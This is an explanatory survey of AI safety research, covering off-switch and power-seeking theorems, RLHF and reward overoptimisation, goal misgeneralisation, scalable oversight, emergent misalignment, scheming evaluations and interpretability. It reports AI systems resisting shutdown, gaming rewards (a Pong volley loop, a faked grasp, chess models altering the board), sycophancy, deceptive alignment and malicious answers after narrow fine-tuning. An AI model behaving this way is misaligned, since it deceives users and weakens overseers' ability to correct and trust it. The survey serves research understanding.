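A more uncertain robot defers more readily but is less useful, and this loss gets steeper as the number of possible actions grows, so designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. Some people are also poor judges of when to switch a robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

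Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected to treating the person as irrational and to assuming that the robot's beliefs follow a normal distribution. They made the person a full player in the game. Their criticism applies mainly to the analysis of human error, because the basic result about a perfect judge holds whatever the robot believes.

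Before the off-switch paper, *Corrigibility* had raised a harder objection, that uncertainty helps only if the robot learns about human interests in the right way. Soares and colleagues imagined a robot that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain how to do so. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The off-switch game rules out this mistake by assuming that the robot's goal is the person's utility. It also assumes that the robot can learn about that utility only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch first and learn what the person wanted afterwards.

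### Theorems about power

The informal argument that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek power also has a mathematical version. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved it for certain environments, and NeurIPS published a revised version of the paper in 2021. The paper's agent moves between a finite number of states, like positions in a maze, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible.

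They defined the power of a state as roughly the reward that an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over many reward functions. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets an average of 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets an average of 2/3, because that is the average of the larger of two such numbers, so it has more power.

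The main theorem relies on symmetry. For example, an agent might be able to either shut down or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. If a reward function favours shutdown, swapping shutdown's reward with that of any other outcome produces one that favours staying on. This is why staying on is optimal three times out of four. Turner and colleagues proved that similar symmetries exist in many environments where an agent can be shut down.

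The result is not true by definition, since gaining power can be a detour. In an example from Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the other.

These theorems do not predict that a trained network will seek power. Networks are seldom optimal at anything, and training a network with a reward may not give it the goal of maximising that reward. The objection to Gallow's random desires also applies here, since developers do not pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues left the extension to learned policies for future work. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that similar tendencies appear without optimality in many decision-makers that can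 be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their parameters. But their result holds for most parameter settings, and training does not choose settings at random either.

The theorems do refute the objection that only a machine with human-like instincts could have reason to avoid shutdown.

### Guaranteed safe AI

By 2024, some researchers had moved from studying the general nature of intelligent agents to working on proofs about particular systems. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Steve Omohundro and others proposed a framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that requires three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states the property the system must have, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

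For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, for example, the world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise affect a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that the AI system meets this limit for every patient the model covers.

A guarantee of this kind is only as reliable as the world model. If the patient starts taking a drug that the model omits, the pump could deliver a fatal dose despite a valid safety proof. The framework does not require a complete model, and it recommends conservative ones that allow for more outcomes than are likely. But a model that allows for too many outcomes may rule out every useful dose. In a 2024 essay, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately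 enough to obtain strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats. His objection is weaker for a pump than for an AI scientist whose discoveries could affect the whole world.

Writing a safety specification is an easier form of the old problem of stating what people want, because the specification only has to exclude harm. A limit on blood sugar is easy to write, but it is much harder to define which answers would give dangerous help to a terrorist, because the harm depends on who reads the answer and what they already know.

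Verification becomes very difficult as networks grow. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Understanding how a network worked allowed shorter proofs, but small approximation errors built up and weakened the guarantees. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and perform tasks that nobody can define as precisely.

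Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can avoid some of this difficulty by verifying what a network produces. An untrusted AI system could design the pump's controller and write a proof that it is safe, and a small, trusted program could check the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, and people would not have to understand the AI system. This works better for controllers and software than for conversation or open-ended advice. The British government's research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme based on this approach, first directed by Dalrymple.

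### Formal explanations of networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, looks for explanations of neural networks that are weaker than proofs. A proof must cover every case, while an explanation may only need to give a good estimate of how often something happens. In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formalising such explanations as "heuristic arguments", which start by assuming that two quantities are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

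Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument reaches a conclusion that a better argument can change. For example, suppose two parts of a network are each active on 1% of inputs. With no other information, the best estimate is that both are active at once on 0.01% of inputs. If someone then shows that both respond to the same word, the estimate could rise to nearly 1%.

ARC hopes developers can use such explanations to estimate the probability of a catastrophic action that is too rare to appear in tests. Developers could also explain why a model behaves well in training, then raise an alarm if it later produces similar behaviour for a different reason. This second use is meant to detect the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues described.

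Nobody had found a general method for producing these estimates by the end of 2024. ARC researchers proposed that year that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but found obstacles to turning this principle into a workable definition. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton also tested ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in small language models. Methods that extrapolated from the network's internal activity beat simple random sampling but did worse than importance sampling, an older approach that searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for this bias.

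### What the programmes had delivered by 2026

The early agenda produced precise definitions and several lasting theorems, but MIRI turned to policy without having a design for a safe agent. Academic philosophers have since proved further theorems about the shutdown problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists six research agendas that could address corrigibility, eight that could address instrumental goals, and 29 that could address goals that fail to carry over correctly to new situations. The list shows that these old questions remain open, but it is weaker evidence of how much theory people still do, because it counts agendas rather than researchers and some of the agendas are experimental.

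The problem of self-modification has returned in a more practical form. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes letting programs rewrite themselves only if each change carries a proof that it preserves the required properties. Amin thinks progress in verification and language models makes this worth trying. This task is narrower than MIRI's, because a fixed checker can approve one change at a time without assuming that everything a more intelligent successor might later conclude is correct.

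World models are still the weak point of guaranteed safety. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their surroundings and build a simpler symbolic version for formal checking. Earlier work supplied some of the parts, including ways to measure how much accuracy the simpler version loses, but the complete system is still a proposal. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone do not make an agent safe, because errors in its observations, memory, planning or later updates can also lead to dangerous actions.

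## Experiments on how training shapes behaviour

Theorems about idealised agents do not show how a real network will behave after training, because developers adjust its parameters without writing a goal into it. From 2017 onwards, safety researchers increasingly studied this by experiment. They trained a network on a signal, such as people's ratings of its answers, and then measured its behaviour, often in situations unlike those in training.

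### Learning from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number called a reward. Training makes the actions that earn more reward more likely. For many tasks, nobody can write down the right reward. For a robot learning to scramble an egg, for example, a formula using its sensor readings would probably reward something other than a well-scrambled egg.

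In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues let people supply the reward by making comparisons. While an agent practised in a simulated world, software picked pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices, and the agent learned to earn high scores. People kept comparing new clips as the agent improved, so the reward model also learned from the agent's newer behaviour.

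If the reward model gives two clips the total scores r₁ and r₂, its predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

The probability that the reward model gives to a person choosing a clip depends only on the difference between the two clips' scores. Equal scores give each clip a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring clip 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's actual choice, as in language model training. If the person picks a clip that leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If they pick the other one, the loss is about 2.1, and training changes the scores much more.

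On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons, and on one game the agent never got past the first level. The method also worked for behaviour that had no reward formula. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make.

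Christiano and colleagues cite experiments with human feedback from as early as 2009. Their main contribution was to reduce the amount of feedback needed enough to make the method practical for deep networks. Under a wide definition of AI safety, the older experiments would add to the field's early empirical work.

Five years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. A reward model learned from the pairs of answers in each ranking, 36 pairs for a ranking of nine, using essentially the same formula as in 2017. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers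 that the reward model scored highly.

This last step included a penalty for drifting too far from the model that had imitated the contractors. For each answer, the training software calculated

reward − β × log(p_new / p_old),

where p_new is the answer's probability under the model in training, p_old is its probability under the earlier model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times as likely as before. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the answer loses 0.23 of its reward. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from ordinary answers and may give high scores to strange ones that no person would like.

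Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt that helped it follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic passages than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but was no better on tests of social bias.

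These results showed that a modest amount of human feedback could make a language model far more useful, but they did not settle whose wishes it should follow. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

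### Gaming the reward

Specification gaming means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Christiano and colleagues saw it when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. An agent playing Pong, a video game like table tennis, sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what made play good. Collecting new comparisons during training helped because people could rate a trick poorly once the agent discovered it.

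New comparisons cannot correct a mistake that the human judges do not notice. In another experiment from the same project, a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without grasping it. The judges mistook this for a real grasp, so the reward model learned to reward it.

Language models have a similar fault called sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user over a correct one. RLHF can encourage sycophancy even when the reward model predicts human preferences accurately, because the error is in the preferences themselves.

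### How much optimisation is too much

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in RLHF. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller models. As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

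They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other way was reinforcement learning. They measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p_new / p_old) over the new model's answers. This is the same quantity that InstructGPT's drift penalty limits. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R followed these curves:

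- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, αd is the improvement that optimisation would bring if the reward model stayed equally reliable, and the term with β is the damage done as the reward model becomes less reliable. Both α and β are constants fitted to the results, and their values differ between the two methods. This β is unrelated to the strength of the drift penalty.

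For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Improvement (αd) | Damage (βd²) | Gold reward (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 2.00 | 1.16 |

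With these numbers, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,000. In general, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. It falls more gradually because the logarithm grows slowly.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than fitting a curve to results already known. They attribute the damage mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra words had stopped helping.

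Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Larger language models did not over-optimise more than smaller ones, though the experiment compared only two sizes. The drift penalty did no better than stopping training early, since the gold reward at a given distance was the same with or without it. This casts some doubt on a standard part of RLHF, but Gao and colleagues warned that the finding might depend heavily on their settings.

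The experiment's main weakness is that the gold reward came from another network rather than from people, so the curves leave out cases where human judges prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want, as with sycophancy. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and the curves might not hold for models that could.

Many developers have since adopted methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, and over-optimisation appears there too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, found that the reinforcement learning formula described these methods well. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape Gao and colleagues had found for best-of-n sampling, fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established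 than the exact formula. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues also found no clear law for how the result depends on the amount of preference data, which is what a developer would most want to know when deciding how many comparisons to buy.

### Goals that fail outside training

A system can learn an unintended goal even when its reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the agent was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

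They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from ordinary failure, in which the agent gets stuck or runs into an enemy. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its behaviour must be better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a policy that is not optimising for anything.

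The experiment gave a concrete example of the inner alignment problem that Hubinger and colleagues had described in 2019. In every training level, the agent would earn the same reward whether its goal was to move right or to get the coin. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin, but the results favoured "move right" as its goal.

The same thing happened with other kinds of cues. An agent that learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had apparently learned colour and not shape. Nothing in its training made that choice wrong, which shows how much a reward can leave unspecified. In a game that rewarded opening chests with keys,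 an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting them when it had more than it could use, as if they were valuable in themselves.

More varied training greatly reduced the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with a different method, in which the agent kept learning in the changed levels without any reward there.

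These remedies are easy to apply in a game where the researchers know which two goals the agent might confuse. Developers of a general-purpose model would have to guess which of its possible goals had matched the intended one throughout training. The experiments show that goal misgeneralisation happens, but they provide little evidence of how often it happens in large models, because the agents were small and the researchers built the ambiguity into the games.

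### Supervising a more capable model

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which becomes harder as models take on work that few people understand. Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise such models. By 2024, researchers had tested two of the main ideas on language models.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), from OpenAI's Superalignment team, asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* whether a capable model could learn well from a less capable supervisor. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The small model labelled a set of examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. They hoped that the larger model could already do the task and would learn from the labels which task to do, without copying the mistakes.

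They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

The ceiling is the large model's score when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points between the supervisor's score and the ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0%, and one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 100%.

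The researchers tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people preferred. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to trust its own confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the typical recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

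The method worked worst at predicting human preferences, the task for which RLHF would need it most. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. In the illustration, such a student would score 63%. On chess puzzles, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. Training a chain of progressively larger models, each on labels from the previous one, improved the chess results but did not help with preferences.

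Students with much weaker supervisors often improved at first and then got worse as they learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. This closely resembles over-optimisation, where more training on a flawed signal also eventually does harm. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this with mathematical bounds on the student's errors. It concludes that the supervisor needs to be fairly accurate, that its confidence in its labels needs to match their accuracy, and that the student should not train on them for too long.

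Burns and colleagues thought their experiment might be easier than the real problem in two ways. The large models had already been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks, whereas a model with superhuman abilities would have no such examples to learn from. Future models might also imitate human mistakes more easily than the large models in the experiment imitated a small model's mistakes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a weak supervisor can bring out knowledge a model already has than that people could supervise a model far more capable than they are.

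In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different approach called debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. The researchers assumed that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read and quote the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments. Software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

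| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy of model judges | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The full story | 92.5% | 89% (from an earlier study) |

Measured with the formula from the weak-to-strong experiment, debate closed a little over 60% of the gap for model judges, compared with about 13% for consultancy. The accuracy figure for humans who read the full story is probably too low, because Khan and colleagues used only questions that every earlier reader with enough time had answered correctly. Human judges also had a good sense of when they were right. In debates where the judge asked no questions, they were at least 75% confident in about two-thirds of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct.

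The most encouraging finding was that debates led to more accurate verdicts when the researchers selected the most persuasive of many draft arguments, because debaters improved more at defending the right answer than the wrong one. With consultancy, the same selection made verdicts less accurate. Optimising a lone adviser to win approval rewards convincing falsehoods, which an opponent in a debate would have reason to expose.

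Consultancy is a harsh baseline, though, since a real assistant would not argue for a false answer half the time. The debaters also differed from the judges only in having read the story, whereas future models may reason in ways a judge cannot follow. Many disputes also have no source text that software could use to verify quotations. Khan and colleagues add that RLHF had already made their models somewhat honest, so the results may not carry over to deceptive models.

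*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives another reason for caution about human judges. People in the study talked with a single language model, which argued for true or false claims. When they started with little confidence in the right answer, the model was about as persuasive for false claims as for true ones. Arguing for the truth also helped language models less than it helped human persuaders, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general. No opponent corrected the model, so the setting was closer to consultancy than to debate, but the result suggests that judges would rely on the debate itself for much of their protection against false arguments.

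### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing could make it behave badly in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They took GPT-4o, which already behaved as a helpful assistant, and trained it further on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, "praising dictators and recommending crimes", as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts it. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), roughly 20% of GPT-4o's answers were malicious, as were about 50% of those from the newer GPT-4.1.

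In a control experiment, the requests asked for the same insecure code as material for a security course, and the wider bad behaviour largely disappeared, so the code alone could not explain the effect. One explanation is that a model trained to give users dangerous code without an innocent reason learns to act like a malicious character, which also affects its answers on subjects other than programming.

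Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the effect with other training data, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had received no safety training (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They linked it to features inside the models that resemble such a character. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Other researchers have found the effect after training on bad medical advice and on examples of reward hacking, another name for specification gaming. The reward hacking result is the most worrying for developers because it suggests that a model that learns to cheat during ordinary training could become harmful in other ways.

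By 2026, several studies had questioned how strong and how specific emergent misalignment is. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) trained models on unusual but harmless preferences, then asked them eight of Betley's questions 150 times each. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were graded as misaligned after training on odd aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on a taste for toilet humour and similar subjects. Another study had reported a rate of about 4% after training on insecure code. Some apparent emergent misalignment may therefore come from any unusual training, though this cannot explain rates of 20% to 50%. The language model that graded the answers might also have counted some as misaligned when they were merely strange or disgusting.

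*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile than earlier work implied. At first, a few good examples seemed to correct the models' behaviour almost immediately, much as Wang and colleagues had reported. But after the researchers removed a superficial difference between the sets of training examples, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. Quick corrections may therefore depend partly on the form of the examples as well as their content.

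Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, argue that a single rate of misalignment leaves out too much. The rate depends on a few questions, the choice of judge and the cut-off for a bad answer, and it can count a loss of ability as malice. They tested eight models on 13 sets of training data, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, and compared the results with those from training on matching harmless data. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways.

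No method yet reliably stops narrow bad behaviour from spreading. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites a comparison of several methods, none of which let a model fully learn the narrow behaviour while preventing the spread. The study also found broad agreement across models on which training examples are harmful, but the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, so a filter designed for one model may miss examples that matter for another.

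### The dispute over artificial tests

In 2024, researchers also reported that language models can sometimes deceive the people who train them. These reports contributed to a dispute about how much researchers can learn from situations they design to bring out bad behaviour. Other researchers studied how developers could safely use a model they do not trust.

The best-known criticism is *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They examined research on "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and argued that it was not rigorous enough to support a firm conclusion about whether AI systems can scheme.

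In the ape-language studies they compared this work to, a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words creatively. Researchers collected such moments without asking how many were likely to happen by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

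Summerfield and colleagues blamed the failure on excitement about a striking hypothesis, researchers' personal stake in the answer, reliance on anecdotes without proper controls, and lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. They saw similar weaknesses in research on scheming. For example, some studies quote a model's written reasoning as if it were a direct record of the model's thoughts, although researchers disagree about whether it is.

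Another problem is distinguishing capability from propensity. A model may be able to do something harmful when instructed to, yet have no tendency to do it otherwise. In one study, language models playing chess against a much stronger program sometimes altered the board in their favour, especially when told that they could not win by normal play. This could reflect a general tendency to seek power, but the models could also have read the instruction to win too literally or taken the remark about normal play as a hint. An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing the instructions and comparing how often the models cheat. Summerfield and colleagues want more such comparisons, clearer theories, and less language that attributes human motives to models.

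Researchers can defend such tests on the grounds that one clear example, even in a contrived situation, shows that a model is capable of a behaviour. Safety testers need to know this before a model is in wide use, and waiting for the behaviour to appear naturally could be dangerous. An artificial setting also lets researchers change one detail at a time, which is hard to do with incidents outside the laboratory.

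This defence works for claims about what models can do, but claims about how often they do it need realistic conditions and a comparison group. The better experiments on training show that such controls are possible. Langosco and colleagues tested a rival explanation for where their agent was running, and Betley and colleagues kept the code the same but changed its stated purpose. Summerfield and colleagues, though critical, think models could plausibly learn to scheme, because training often rewards the wrong thing and human writing is full of deceptive plans. They also accept that publishing preliminary findings early can be useful.

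### Automated alignment researchers

AI systems have begun to do some of this experimental work. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested AI agents on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data meant to reduce a failure on several public benchmarks without making the model much less capable.

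The best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had used. These checks matter because a benchmark, like a reward model, is a proxy, so a method could improve the score without improving the behaviour.

In the study, 28 experienced researchers also designed methods for the same benchmarks, and theirs did less well than the agents' best. However, the researchers had at most eight hours and only one attempt each, so comparing their methods with the agents' best favours the agents. The result is therefore stronger evidence that automated research can be useful than that it has overtaken human experts. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

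Automation is easiest to trust where a good test of success already exists, as it did for all ten failures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about research that has no such test, such as judging whether a body of evidence shows that a new model is safe. AI agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the research. If developers relied on that work to align a more capable successor, they could deploy the successor with false confidence in its safety.

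## Studies of the internal workings of models

Interpretability researchers study what a network computes on the way to its output, because behaviour alone does not reveal why a model acts as it does, and the reason can determine what it does next. The CoinRun agent's unintended goal, for example, showed only when researchers moved the coin. A deceptively aligned model would pass any test it recognised as a test. The basic reasoning, given in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025), is that people who understand how a model makes decisions can better assess whether it is safe. Interpretability has been the largest area of safety research at the main machine-learning conferences since 2023.

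Much of this work depends on distinguishing correlation from causation. Suppose a quantity inside a model rises whenever the model processes Spanish text. That correlation doesn't show that the quantity affects the model's behaviour. To show that it does, researchers have to change the quantity, leave the rest of the network alone, and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

### Circuits and superposition

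In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that researchers could understand an image-recognition network piece by piece. Such a network consists of layers of neurons, units that each combine numbers from earlier layers into a single number, called an activation. Olah's team found neurons that responded to curves, wheels or windows. They also traced circuits, groups of connected neurons that do an identifiable job. In one circuit, a neuron detected cars by combining activations from neurons that responded to windows above and wheels below.

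This approach, mechanistic interpretability, was experimental from the start. Researchers soon found that some neurons responded to unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars, so they could not assume that each neuron represented a single concept.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) studied how a network could represent more concepts, or features, than it has neurons. A network may represent each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. Two neurons give a two-dimensional space, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network could fit in three features by spacing their directions 120° apart. To read off how active a feature is, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results.

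| Active features | Numbers stored by the two neurons | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5, 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network treats negative readings as zero, it recovers any single feature perfectly. When two features are active at once, each comes out at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are rarely active together. If each feature were independently active on 1% of inputs, about 99% of the inputs with any active feature would have only one.

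Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress artificial features and recover them, and found that the networks used superposition when the features were rare. Superposition would explain the confusing neurons, since the first neuron in the example changes with all three features. A large model has thousands of dimensions, and vastly more directions than that can be almost at right angles to one another.

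### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo superposition. It takes a list of activations, x, from the model and has two parts. The encoder calculates the strength of each of a large number of possible features:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ).

The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions, dᵢ, in proportion to their strengths:

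x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, the directions dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to reduce the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the SAE from using many features at once, and λ sets its weight. In the three-feature example, the SAE could rebuild the numbers 0.5 and 0.87 from A and B at strength 1. It could also use A and B at strength 2 and C at strength 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel out. Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a penalty of 2λ and the second a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the first, which uses fewer features.

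The penalty also makes the estimated strengths slightly too low. If only A is active, at strength 1, and λ is 0.2, an exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.2, while a reconstruction at strength 0.9 has a lower loss of 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this problem by separating the choice of active features from the estimate of their strengths (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

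### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers first showed that SAEs worked on small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained three SAEs on activations from the middle of the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million in use.

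To label a feature, the researchers read the passages that activated it most strongly. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, although they had trained the SAE only on text. For four features with straightforward meanings, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 examples each fitted the label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). Text that activated a feature strongly fitted its label well, while text that activated it weakly fitted less well. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

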